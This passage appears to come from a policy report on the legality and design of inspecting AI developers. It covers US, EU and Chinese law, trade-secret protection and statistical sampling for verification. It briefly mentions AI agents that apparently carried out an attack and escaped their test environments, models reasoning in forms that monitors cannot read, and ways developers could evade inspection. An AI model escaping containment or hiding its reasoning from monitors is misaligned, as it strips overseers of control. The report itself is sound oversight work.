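The Supreme Court has since made this exception harder to use. *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015) struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest records to the police on demand. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a business outside the closely regulated industries must have a chance to challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty.

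The majority thought this would cause the police little trouble. An officer could issue a demand for the register herself, on a simple form, and a judge would get involved only if the hotel objected. If she suspected the owner would alter the register before the judge ruled, she could guard it. The equivalent at an AI company would be to freeze deletions and seal a copy of the records until the judge decides.

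The city had also argued that hotels were closely regulated. The Supreme Court replied that in 45 years it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Hotels needed licences and had to meet sanitary standards, but so did many other businesses, and running a hotel was not inherently dangerous.

### Constant tracking

None of these cases involved inspectors stationed permanently on site. The closest recent case on continuous monitoring concerns a 2020 Commerce Department rule for charter fishing boats in the Gulf of Mexico. The rule required each boat to carry a device that reported the boat's position at least once an hour, every day of the year, even when the owner was using it privately.

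In *Mexican Gulf v. U.S. Dept. of Comm* (2023), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, set the tracking rule aside. It held that the fisheries statute did not authorise the tracking and that the department had not properly considered privacy or costs. The opinion also says that the rule "very likely violated the Fourth Amendment", but the court did not decide that question, and one of the three judges did not join that part of the opinion. The case is therefore a warning to anyone drafting an AI law, but it does not settle whether live monitoring is constitutional.

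Some of the Fifth Circuit's reasoning would matter less for AI. The device cost $3,000 to install and up to $75 a month to run, while a typical charter business earned about $26,000 a year. The device would therefore have taken 13 to 15 per cent of the owner's income in the first year, whereas a large AI developer would barely notice the cost of a monitoring feed. The department was also already receiving reports of every trip, and its lawyer could not name one that was false. The case for AI inspection is stronger, because OpenAI did not realise until afterwards that its own agents had probably carried out the July attack. A legislature could reasonably conclude that company reports come too late.

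That record supports live access to network logs much better than live access to staff messages, though. The judges were troubled that the device tracked captains on their days off, and a feed of all staff messages would similarly include medical appointments, union business and complaints about the inspectors.

The law on eavesdropping adds to the difficulty. In Berger v. New York (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let police eavesdrop for two months on a single order, partly because this amounted to a series of searches on one justification. Police wiretap orders now last at most 30 days, though a judge can renew them. Federal wiretap law also generally forbids intercepting messages in transit without a court order or the consent of a participant. An AI statute would need an exemption from that law, or inspectors could read messages from the company's archive shortly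 after staff send them. This would avoid most of the wiretap problem but would still be a search.

Courts can also block requirements to supply data regularly. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that would have made Airbnb hand over data on its hosts every month. The judge relied largely on Patel and objected to the bulk collection of records on people who were not suspected of wrongdoing.

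### Would AI developers count as closely regulated?

The Fifth Circuit considers four factors when deciding whether an industry is closely regulated: its history of warrantless searches, how extensive its regulations are, whether other states have similar rules, and whether the industry would threaten the public if unregulated.

AI developers would not qualify today for the closely regulated industry exception to the warrant requirement. Inspectors have never routinely searched them without a warrant, they need no licence to train a model, and few states have a law like California's SB 53. The government's best argument is the danger to the public, especially after the July attack. The federal appeals courts disagree about how much weight to give that danger. The Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat it as one factor among several, while the Eighth seems to require it.

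AI development's lack of a regulatory history need not rule out inspections without a warrant. In Donovan v. Dewey (1981), the Supreme Court upheld such inspections of mines and quarries. It reasoned that if history were the only test, the government could never inspect a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, in this way. Congress could therefore make AI development a closely regulated industry, but an inspection clause alone would not be enough. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in New York v. Burger (1987), called it "obvious bootstrapping" to cite the inspections themselves as proof of close regulation. He also pointed out that New York licensed bowling alleys and coffeehouses, which suggests that licensing is not enough either. A court would be more persuaded if inspectors were enforcing detailed rules on isolating tests, securing model parameters and keeping logs, much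 as they enforce safety rules in mines.

The definition of the industry also matters. The judges in the fishing case refused to treat charter boats as part of the wider fishing industry because they caught only 0.2 per cent of the fish. The same reasoning could help an AI law that covers a few companies training the most capable models, but it would hurt one that also covers firms whose staff use AI heavily for office work. This is another reason to exempt those firms.

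The leading developers' location in California may help the government, because appeals from there go to the Ninth Circuit, which has been more generous to inspectors. In Balelo v. Baldrige (1984), it upheld a rule that made tuna boats take federal observers on fishing trips to count the dolphins and porpoises killed in their nets, even though prosecutors could use what they saw. An observer on a fishing trip is more like an inspector stationed at a training run than a junkyard search is. The ruling predates both Burger and Patel, so it may no longer be reliable. But in 2021 the same court held that massage businesses in California were closely regulated, so it evidently does not think Patel barred additions to the list of such industries.

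### Property and trade secrets

A company could also argue that the clause takes its property. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use but requires it to pay for what it takes. A law that relied on taking AI companies' trade secrets could become extremely expensive.

The right to keep people out is a form of property. California used to let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. According to SCOTUSblog's *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this was a physical taking. An inspector allowed on site at any hour, all year, would take up far more of the owner's time and space than the organisers did.

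However, the Supreme Court's *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* makes an exception that could save the AI clause. The government may require access in return for certain benefits, which include permits, licences and registrations, according to the Environmental, Natural Resources, & Energy Law Blog. The Court thought that health and safety inspections would therefore generally not be takings. The blog also notes that Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, worried about many existing inspections, from food to preschools. According to OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, a condition requiring access must have an "essential nexus" with the regulation and be roughly proportional to it. Access to the logs of a test environment is closely connected with containing AI agents, unlike access to the sales team's messages.

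Trade secrets are property too, as the Court held in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984). Monsanto had to give the government research data to register its pesticides. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking. After 1978, the law specified how the government could use and disclose new data. Monsanto had no takings claim over data it submitted after that, because it knew the terms and wanted the registration.

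An AI law should therefore say from the start who may see what inspectors learn. It should not make a blanket promise of secrecy, because the government might then have to pay compensation if it later needed to warn other companies about a danger. The Monsanto ruling does not protect every law that makes disclosure a condition of sale. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette companies to give the state their ingredient lists in order to sell there and allowed the state to publish them.

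Both arguments are weakest where they assume that permission to train a model is a government benefit. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins that way, and distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. AI developers would argue that writing software on their own computers needs nobody's permission. Congress would have to show that large training runs are more like pesticides than raisins, and the incident reports of 2026 would be its main evidence.

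### Inspectors from an international body

Using foreign inspectors may also conflict with the US Constitution's rules for appointing officers. In Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises significant authority under American law must be appointed in a way the Constitution prescribes. An official chosen by an international inspectorate does not meet that requirement.

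The law professor John Yoo argued in 1998 that inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention broke this rule. The usual answer is that the inspectors act under a treaty for an international organisation and hold no office in the US government. No court has settled the question. Panels that include Canadian members have made binding decisions on American import duties since 1989, which provides some practice to rely on, but the courts have never ruled on whether that is constitutional either.

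Congress avoided most of the problem in its 1998 chemical weapons law by leaving compulsion to the US government, which applies for a warrant if an owner refuses entry. The government needs only an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, but a challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. An AI law should not require a criminal warrant for challenge inspections, because the accusing state may not want an American judge to see its intelligence.

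Letting a foreign inspector read logs and report on them is probably constitutional, because she decides nothing. The model clause also lets inspectors stop a training run for up to 72 hours, which looks much more like significant authority. In the United States, an American official on site should give the order to stop, on the foreign inspector's advice. The Supreme Court accepted a similar division of work in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), where a private company helped run a telephone subsidy fund but a federal agency made the final decisions.

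The same caution applies to later changes in the rules. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington held that later decisions by the ozone treaty's members were not enforceable law in American courts. If an AI inspectorate's council added a new type of record to the list that inspectors may read, an American agency would have to adopt the change before it became binding in the United States. The previous section's outline, which lets changes take effect unless the legislature objects, would also need rewording, because since INS v. Chadha (1983) Congress has been able to block an agency's decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

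### Europe: raids on company offices

European law does not always require a warrant before officials enter a business, and puts more weight on whether the search was necessary and a court could review it properly. Article 7 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life, the home and communications, and Article 52 allows limits on these rights if the limits have a basis in law and are necessary and proportionate. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty with its own court in Strasbourg, is very similar.

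The Strasbourg court extended this protection to company premises in Société Colas Est v. France (2002). French competition officials had raided 56 companies on the same day without a judge's approval and taken thousands of documents. The court found a violation of Article 8 because the law let the officials themselves decide the number, length and scope of inspections, which the AI clause also does.

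Inspectors do not always need a judge's approval in advance. In Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic (2014), competition officials had inspected a bakery company without a warrant and fined it for not cooperating fully. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because no Czech court had properly examined afterwards whether the inspection was necessary. Such a review might have made up for the lack of a warrant.

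The European Commission conducts unannounced inspections in competition cases, known as dawn raids, under a 2003 regulation. The decision ordering a raid must state its subject and purpose, and the Commission must have reasonable grounds for suspicion. It can fine a company that refuses up to 1 per cent of its turnover. If the Commission needs police help and national law requires a judge's approval, the judge may check that the use of force is not arbitrary or excessive. Only the EU courts can decide whether the raid was lawful.

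In Deutsche Bahn v. Commission (2015), the EU's Court of Justice accepted raids without a warrant because the EU courts could review them fully afterwards. But it cancelled two of the Commission's three inspection decisions because the Commission had told its officials before the first raid about a separate suspicion that the decision for that raid did not mention, and they had returned with documents about it. American law is more permissive. In Burger, the Supreme Court held that an otherwise proper inspection does not become unlawful because the officers find evidence of other crimes. An AI inspector who continuously reads messages will learn things unrelated to AI safety, so a European version of the clause needs a firm rule on what she may do with them.

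The competition cases are an imperfect guide, because dawn raids start from a suspicion and last a few days. Permanent inspection without suspicion is closer to banking supervision, where the European Central Bank can inspect large banks on site as part of its ordinary work. Euratom's inspectors also need no suspicion. Both examples suggest that European law can permit routine inspection of a dangerous or sensitive industry, but neither gives officials live access to everyone's messages.

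Access to large amounts of data can be lawful. In Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway (2013), tax officials demanded a copy of everything on a server that several companies shared. The Strasbourg court accepted this because Norwegian law contained enough safeguards, including a right to complain and limits on what the officials could keep. Employees also have rights. In Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017), a company had read an engineer's private messages on a work account. The court faulted the Romanian courts for not checking whether he had known how closely his employer could monitor him, or whether something less intrusive would have been enough. AI companies would have to tell their staff clearly that inspectors can read work messages, and give them somewhere else to discuss private matters.

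Review also has to be quick. The Commission raided Deutsche Bahn in 2011, and the final judgment came four years later. The judgment still helped the company because it affected which documents the Commission could use against it. An AI developer would gain much less from winning four years after an inspector had read its secrets.

### China: secrets, data and espionage

Chinese courts cannot strike down a national statute, so an American-style constitutional challenge is impossible. Article 40 of China's constitution protects the privacy of correspondence. Only the police and prosecutors, not AI inspectors, may use its exceptions for national security and criminal investigations. Three statutes pose more practical obstacles, because each could make ordinary cooperation with a foreign inspector an offence.

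China's Data Security Law of 2021 is the most direct legal barrier. Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the approval of the Chinese authorities. If the consequences are serious, a company that does so can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its business licence. It is not clear whether an international inspectorate counts as a foreign law enforcement body, and companies would not want to risk these penalties to find out. The article also requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties that China has joined, so an AI treaty could provide a lawful route.

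China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. Chinese officials decide what is secret, so they could classify a company's training methods, and an inspector could not contest the decision in court.

China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers more than state secrets. Its definition of espionage includes obtaining for foreign organisations "documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests. Training logs from a leading AI laboratory could easily qualify. The danger is greater for Chinese employees than for the inspectors, who would probably have immunity. Under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, anyone who illegally provides state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation can be imprisoned for five to ten years, or for life in the worst cases. An engineer will not speak freely to an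 inspector while that risk remains, even if the treaty includes protections for witnesses.

China has nevertheless admitted foreign inspectors when it saw a reason to. OPCW teams visit its chemical plants. In 2022, after years of refusing on grounds that included secrecy, it also let American regulators inspect the work of auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong. The US Congress had passed a law that would have removed Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if the refusal continued. More than 30 American officials spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the auditors' papers, and their agency reported complete access. Letting inspectors read files on past audits in Hong Kong is a much smaller concession than allowing a live feed from a laboratory in Beijing, but it shows that Chinese secrecy law leaves room for an agreement when the government wants one.

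### A clause with a better chance

The clause could survive in more places if it gave up some of its breadth. A revised version might read:

> (1) No one may carry out covered AI development without a licence, and inspection under this section is a condition of the licence. (2) A judge may issue a renewable warrant for continuous inspection of a licensed site for up to 90 days. The warrant must name the site, the systems and the categories of record that inspectors may read. (3) While covered work is under way, inspectors may be present at any hour and read job logs, network logs, compute records and test results live. They may search the work messages of staff assigned to that work, but must record each search and delete irrelevant material. (4) A developer may file an objection with a judge, who must rule within 72 hours. The developer must preserve the records until the ruling and faces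 no penalty for objecting in good faith. (5) An inspector who reasonably believes that a model is acting outside its authorised environment may read the relevant logs at once.

The changes would do different work in each system:

| Change | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence condition | Fits the Cedar Point exception; helps to make the industry closely regulated | Gives companies clear notice, but inspections must still be proportionate | Lets the authorities approve access once, before work begins |
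| 90-day warrant | Supplies the neutral approval that Barlow's requires | Answers the objection in Colas Est | Adds little without an independent court |
| Listed types of data | Limits the scope of the search | Helps to show that access is necessary | Gives staff a list of what they may lawfully share |
| Ruling within 72 hours | Provides the review that Patel requires | Provides review while it can still help | Would have to come from a panel set up by the treaty |

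The licence is the most valuable change in the United States, but it may not be enough on its own to authorise inspections. An appeal ruling described by the Animal Legal & Historical Center revived a claim that a licensing law had unconstitutionally made business owners give up their Fourth Amendment rights. Having both the licence and a warrant is safer, because the inspection can continue if a court rejects one of them.

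Standing warrants would not burden the courts much. Inspecting ten developers with five sites each would require about 200 warrants a year, each lasting 90 days. The legal risk is greater, because judges are used to administrative warrants for a single inspection, and 90 days is three times the limit for a police wiretap. If a court objected, Congress could shorten the period to 30 days for messages and keep 90 days for machine logs, which contain much less information about anyone's private life.

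Subsection (5) exists because an attack like the one in July could be over before the judge rules on an objection. American law already allows searches without a warrant in an emergency, and Patel does not change that exception. The subsection covers only the logs relevant to the emergency, so an inspector could not use it to search a year of messages.

In China, the list in subsection (3) would need the force of a treaty and a matching exemption in all three statutes. Otherwise an official could classify the network logs the day before an inspection. An engineer who had shown them to inspectors a week earlier would then not know whether she had committed a crime.

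## Protecting trade secrets, model weights and state secrets

An inspector who can read enough of a developer's logs, code and messages to judge its conduct can also learn how to build its models. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff and describes it as the central political problem for some AI agreements. No rule can remove the risk of leaks, but a law can reduce it a good deal by setting separate rules for model weights, training methods and military work.

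### Three kinds of secret

Inspectors rarely need to read a model's weights, or parameters. They need to run the model and confirm, by comparing hashes, that it is the one in use. A law can therefore forbid everyone, including inspectors, to take weights off the premises. Engineers can also make theft physically difficult by limiting the speed of the inspectors' only connection to the outside. At 10 megabytes a day, which is plenty for written reports, copying a two-terabyte model would take more than 500 years.

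Training methods are harder to protect because a person can remember them. An inspector who learns that a laboratory has found a better way to score a model's attempts at a task can take that idea with her, and searching her as she leaves won't reveal it. She can't avoid learning some methods, since she has to read training tasks and some code to find out which abilities a developer is adding. Protecting these methods therefore requires limits on what she reads, how she may use it and where she works next.

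Even the existence of a military project may be secret, so a government may be unwilling to list what it wants to hide. It could instead move such work to separate chips, which its own officials would inspect, and tell foreign inspectors only how much compute the work used. Harack and colleagues also advise states not to put AI facilities next to other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that later inspections cause less alarm. If a developer trains one model for civilian and military customers, the shared training should stay under ordinary inspection, and only the later military training should move to the separate chips. The number of exempt chips would have to be small, because a thousand H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

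### Managed access in nuclear and chemical inspection

Nuclear and chemical inspectors already visit sites that hold secrets, under rules known as managed access. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, keep weapons-related knowledge from spreading, or meet safety and security requirements. These arrangements must not stop the agency from doing what is needed to give credible assurance that the site contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

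The Chemical Weapons Convention describes the methods in more detail. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of entering them all. It may also limit the analysis of samples to whether certain chemicals are present, which keeps the plant's other products secret. Most of this would work at an AI company, except logging off the computers, because they hold the main evidence.

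The Convention's rule for former weapons factories suits AI better. For ten years after a state converts such a factory to peaceful use, inspectors can enter at any time and observe every area, activity and piece of equipment, according to the OPCW's treaty text. On the rest of the plant site, they have managed access. An AI law could similarly give inspectors full access to test environments and the networks around them, where the July attacks began, and managed access to research.

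These rules also need to be in national law. Australia's chemical weapons statute (Federal Register of Legislation, 2014) has a section on managed access next to provisions on facility agreements, which settle how inspectors will work at a particular site. Such an agreement would spare resident AI inspectors from arguing about access to every file. A developer might stall the negotiations, so the law should impose standard terms until the developer signs.

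### What inspectors would see at an AI company

Inspectors would read records on the company's machines, in its building, and take no copies away. The company would want a list of every file they opened so it could trace a leak. To stop managers from using the list to follow the inspection, an outside custodian could keep it and open it only after a suspected leak. Software could hide particular fields, roughly as follows:

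| Material | What the inspector sees | What the developer may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs from test environments | Everything | Nothing |
| Job logs | Chips, hours, start times and the staff responsible | Technical settings of the training method |
| Training tasks | The type of each task, and a random sample in full | The remaining tasks |
| Code | The parts that control isolation, logging and permissions | The model's architecture and training algorithm |
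| Weights | Hashes and test results | The numbers themselves |
| Military work on separate chips | Total compute | Everything else |

If an inspector needs information that the developer has hidden, a neutral expert could read it and answer a question that both sides have agreed on. For example, if a developer hides its new architecture, as Anthropic does from METR, the inspector could ask whether it lets the model reason in a form that the company's monitors can't read. The expert would answer yes or no and explain only as much as the question requires. Because she would learn the secret, the developer should have some say in choosing her, but the inspectorate should pay her.

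Developers might use these protections to hide violations. The expert could test for this by opening some of the hidden records at random. If 10 records out of 1,000 show a violation, opening 50 gives about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one, and opening 200 gives about 89 per cent. Repeating the smaller check monthly would also work, with about a 95 per cent chance over six months of catching a company that kept breaking the rules at the same rate.

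### Whether the secrets would leak anyway

The Whole-Lab Inspection plan omits most of these precautions. AI Frontiers argues that states can already steal AI companies' trade secrets, so admitting a rival's inspectors would change little. Employees move between laboratories, publish research and describe breakthroughs on the company Slack. Even if companies stopped this, a foreign state could bribe or coerce staff, exploit flaws in networking software, or plant spyware in hardware before delivery. A country that raced ahead would therefore probably lose its secrets to its rival even without inspections.

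This argument is fairly convincing for general training methods, which spread quickly, but less so for a complete and current view of a company's work. Harack and colleagues doubt that hacking and espionage can give a state reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centres. If spying could do that, the United States and China would hardly need inspectors. The plan is worth having only if inspectors learn much more than spies do, and some of what they learn will be valuable to a competitor.

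Stealing secrets is also less risky for an inspector with immunity than for a spy, because she can open the files as part of her job and doesn't risk prison. Even with read-only access, she can photograph or remember what she sees. Her spying is also harder to stop. A company that discovers a hacker can change its passwords, but expelling inspectors may cause the whole agreement to collapse, so a government may tolerate suspected spying for longer.

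The country whose companies are ahead would lose more from leaks during inspections. An agreed slowdown would reduce the loss, because a rival that learned a method could not immediately use it to train a more capable model, but that protection would end with the agreement. Even if a determined state can steal almost anything, most companies and criminal groups can't, and a careless inspector could expose secrets they couldn't otherwise get.

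History gives some support for protecting weights and military work more strictly than methods. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that avoiding leaks that pose serious security risks has been politically crucial to international verification, and avoiding leaks of trade secrets somewhat less so.

### Spying through the UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) quotes the reply of UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler: "Are we spies? Absolutely not!"

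The American government confirmed part of the story, saying that it had installed equipment at UNSCOM's request to intercept the Iraqi security services' coded radio messages, which could show how Iraq was hiding its weapons. It gave UNSCOM the relevant messages and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. The newspapers reported that the intelligence had also helped the United States choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. American officials blamed Iraq for having the same organisations guard both the weapons and the regime.

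In March, the Washington Post reported a second operation, which UNSCOM apparently had not known about. In 1996 American technicians had installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* recounts that they hid antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders, which had nothing to do with the inspectors' task. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not say whether it had kept this from UNSCOM.

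Iraq had already banned the inspections the previous August, but the reports made them harder to restart. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished, and Arms Control Today said the commission's credibility might be beyond repair. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, and UN weapons inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

A panel's report to the UN Security Council recommended that the UN employ more inspectors directly and buy monitoring equipment independently. UNSCOM had relied mainly on staff lent and paid by governments. About half of the inspectors at UNSCOM's successor still came from governments, but the agency recruited the rest through advertisements, according to the Mail & Guardian.

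The panel also wanted intelligence to flow only towards the inspectors. *Seeking the Truth* (Powell, 2004) reports that Hans Blix, who led the new body, agreed that agencies should offer tips and expect nothing in return. The Institute for Science and International Security objected that inspectors also need to share information with governments, for example to ask a supplier country about a suspicious machine. An AI inspectorate could let its staff ask narrow questions, such as who bought a chip with a given serial number, but forbid them to pass on anything the question doesn't require.

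An AI inspectorate that puts its own devices on a company's network could easily repeat the camera scandal. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host check inspectors' equipment on arrival and refuse anything that does not match its approved description, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. This check might not reveal an antenna hidden inside an approved device. Inspectors could bring two identical devices and let the host choose which one to install and which to take apart.

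### Who the inspectors are

The Convention's confidentiality annex is as binding as the main text, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them until five years after they leave, by which time most training methods would be out of date. After a serious breach, the director-general can waive an inspector's immunity so that a court can try her, but the organisation itself is not liable. That would be a bigger problem for AI companies, which would want someone able to pay for the damage. A right to sue the government over an inspector's leak, as exists in the US, would solve this.

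Low pay makes it harder to recruit inspectors and to protect secrets. Senior AI engineers earn at least four times as much as most nuclear and chemical inspectors, according to figures from Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Matching the lower end of industry pay would be affordable. Sixty inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $30 million a year, about as much as renting 100,000 chips for six days at $2 an hour each. A levy on developers could cover this, though governments may dislike paying inspectors more than ministers.

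The OPCW's seven-year limit on employment would be a mistake for AI, because every inspector who knew a developer's methods would soon need another job. Rotating inspectors between companies helps keep them independent, but an inspector who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic takes OpenAI's secrets with her. The inspectorate could rotate most of its staff but leave the few who read training methods assigned to the same company for longer.

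The inspectorate should pay former inspectors during any waiting period before they can join an AI company, because few engineers would become inspectors if it meant a year without income afterwards. A statute should set the waiting period, since California generally doesn't enforce contracts that prevent people from working for a competitor. Inspectors should also sell any shares they hold in AI companies and chip makers, including shares from an earlier job.

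The United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, so a foreign inspector of military AI work would have to rely on a cleared American to answer her questions, and her government might not believe the answers. A sealed meter on the military chips would at least let her check how much compute they used.

States will also want to reject particular inspectors, usually because of their nationality. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has 30 days to refuse a proposed inspector and need not give a reason. It can withdraw its acceptance later, but it can't remove an inspector from a team once the OPCW has announced the inspection. An inspection at an AI company might last for years, and under that rule the state couldn't remove an inspector it distrusted during that time. A better rule would let the state object at any time but keep the inspector in place until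 a replacement arrives.

### Technology that would reveal less

Privacy-preserving verification would let a developer prove that it had followed a rule without showing inspectors the underlying data. Harack and colleagues describe a system with two data centres. While a job runs in the developer's data centre, hardware records hashes of the code, data and weights. The developer later sends the originals, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that two countries have built and guard together. Computers there compare the originals with the hashes, so the developer can't substitute a harmless version. They then run the inspectors' secret tests and release only the results.

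The hashes could come from "confidential computing", a feature of some current AI chips that lets outsiders confirm what a chip has run without seeing the data. They could also come from new devices on the data centre's network. In either case, a yes-or-no result reveals almost nothing about a trillion weights, but it can confirm that a laboratory uses a particular method. The two sides would therefore have to agree on what kinds of question the tests may be used to answer.

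Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues likewise expected that states could evade the technical methods until research had made substantial progress. Their assessments vary by method:

| Method | Main advantage | State of readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Could give the fullest record of what the chips did | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
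| Devices that read traffic between chips | Can be added to existing chips | Needs new equipment and ways to analyse the traffic |
| Power meters and other sensors, with jobs partly rerun | Can be added to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; needs trusted computers for the reruns |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Need little new technology | Available soonest, but of uncertain effectiveness |

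Harack and colleagues thought devices outside the chips might take only months to design and install, but expected new features inside chips to take several years. The more recent proposals do not depend on either. In August 2026, AI Frontiers still preferred human inspectors and treated privacy-preserving tools as optional. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) suggests that developers could send confidential lists of their hardware to an inspectorate, much as states send declarations to the IAEA. This needs no new technology, but she rates it as hardly feasible until an international body exists to receive the lists.

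For now, inspectors have to rely on logs, interviews and their own presence, although Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement could rest on human checks alone. Inspectors will still have to do some of this work after the technology matures. The methods that Baker and colleagues studied are for jobs that use thousands of chips for months, so they could miss a short round of post-training that adds a dangerous skill. A meter also can't show what staff knew about a problem. As the devices pass independent tests, the law could first reduce inspectors' access to compute records, which machines can check best, and keep their access to test environments and staff.

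## Can inspectors tell whether the rules are being kept?

Even with all the access they need, inspectors have three separate tasks. They check whether declared work matches the developer's description and follows the rules, check whether the developer has declared all the work done on its known chips, and look for undeclared sites. A developer can pass one check and fail another, for example by keeping completely accurate job logs for a data centre in Texas while running a forbidden project on chips in another country.

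Baker and colleagues adapted this division from the IAEA, which checks that a state's declarations are correct and complete. They point out that a government that wants to cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. Suppose inspectors catch 95 per cent of violations in declared work and 80 per cent of undeclared jobs at known sites, but only 10 per cent of secret sites. The government would then build a secret site, and hiring more people to read logs would not stop it.

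### What the main reports concluded

Three long reports assess these tasks: the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, the RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote at MIRI.

| Task | Harack and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking declared work | Not possible today for rules on data-centre computing; possible after five years of serious effort | Possible by rerunning random parts of a job, once researchers have tested the method properly | Needs computers that both sides trust, which is "a tall order"; tests of models are still immature |
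| Checking that declarations are complete | The same five years, with new hardware in data centres | Possible by comparing chip use with declared work, but small violations could escape | Difficult, and harder as training becomes more efficient and spreads over more sites |
| Finding undeclared sites | Outside observation shows only the broad shape of a country's AI work | Track chips and use whistleblowers and intelligence; satellites are a supplement | Track chips instead of relying on a hunt for secret data centres |

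The reports disagree most about how soon inspections could work. Harack and colleagues expect preparation to take years. Scher and Thiergart, however, think states could probably verify many agreements very soon if they had to, because inspectors inside data centres can often substitute for equipment that does not exist yet.

They disagree partly because they start from different assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement and will open their data centres to get one. Harack and colleagues assume that states will use AI for secret work and that the rules may have to cover it. If a government admits inspectors, the optimists are probably right about rules a person can check by looking, such as whether a test network is isolated. They are less convincing on limits to training compute, which they themselves call difficult to verify.

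The reports also differ in scope. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale work, whereas Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread training over small data centres with little loss. All three reports agree that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the reports share contributors. Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage both worked on the Oxford report, and Brundage is also an author of the RAND paper.

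### Sampling the declared work

Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. They pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random. Starting from the earlier one, they run the declared code on the declared data, using trusted computers, and check whether the result is close to the later one. Baker and colleagues describe several defences against faked records, though testing has been limited. One of the best is to put the training data in a random order that the developer cannot choose. This defence does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data as it trains.

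For much of post-training, inspectors therefore have to read job logs, training tasks and code. A large developer runs far too many jobs for anyone to read them all, so they take a random sample. If k of the N jobs run in a day are forbidden and inspectors review n of them, the chance of picking at least one forbidden job is

**1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)**

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no forbidden job, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that a sample contains at least one.

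In a hypothetical case, a developer runs 2,000 jobs a day, 5 of them forbidden, and inspectors review 100 at random. They have about a 23 per cent chance each day of picking at least one forbidden job. Over ten such days, the chance rises to 92 per cent if each day's sample is independent.

However, reviewers will also flag some innocent jobs. If they wrongly flag 1 per cent of the innocent jobs they read, they will raise about one false alarm a day. They will pick a forbidden job only about once every four days, because 5 per cent of the 5 forbidden jobs is 0.25. Even if they recognise every one, false alarms will outnumber true findings by about four to one. The table shows how the results change with different assumptions.

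| Jobs reviewed a day | Forbidden jobs a day | Share of forbidden jobs that reviewers recognise | Chance of a finding in one day | Chance in ten days | False alarms per true finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | All | 23% | 92% | 4 |
| 100 | 5 | Half | 12% | 72% | 8 |
| 100 | 1 | All | 5% | 40% | 20 |
| 800 | 5 | All | 92% | Over 99% | 4 |

Inspectors who review more jobs find violations sooner, but this does not improve the ratio of false alarms to true findings. To improve it, they need a better way to choose which jobs to read, or a second reviewer who checks each flagged job independently. They could read all of the largest jobs and sample the rest, since a forbidden project that needs a lot of compute is hard to hide among small tasks.

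The ten-day figures are optimistic because the days are not independent. If a developer disguises its forbidden jobs the same way every day, a reviewer who is fooled on Monday will probably be fooled on Tuesday. Rotating reviewers between types of work would help.

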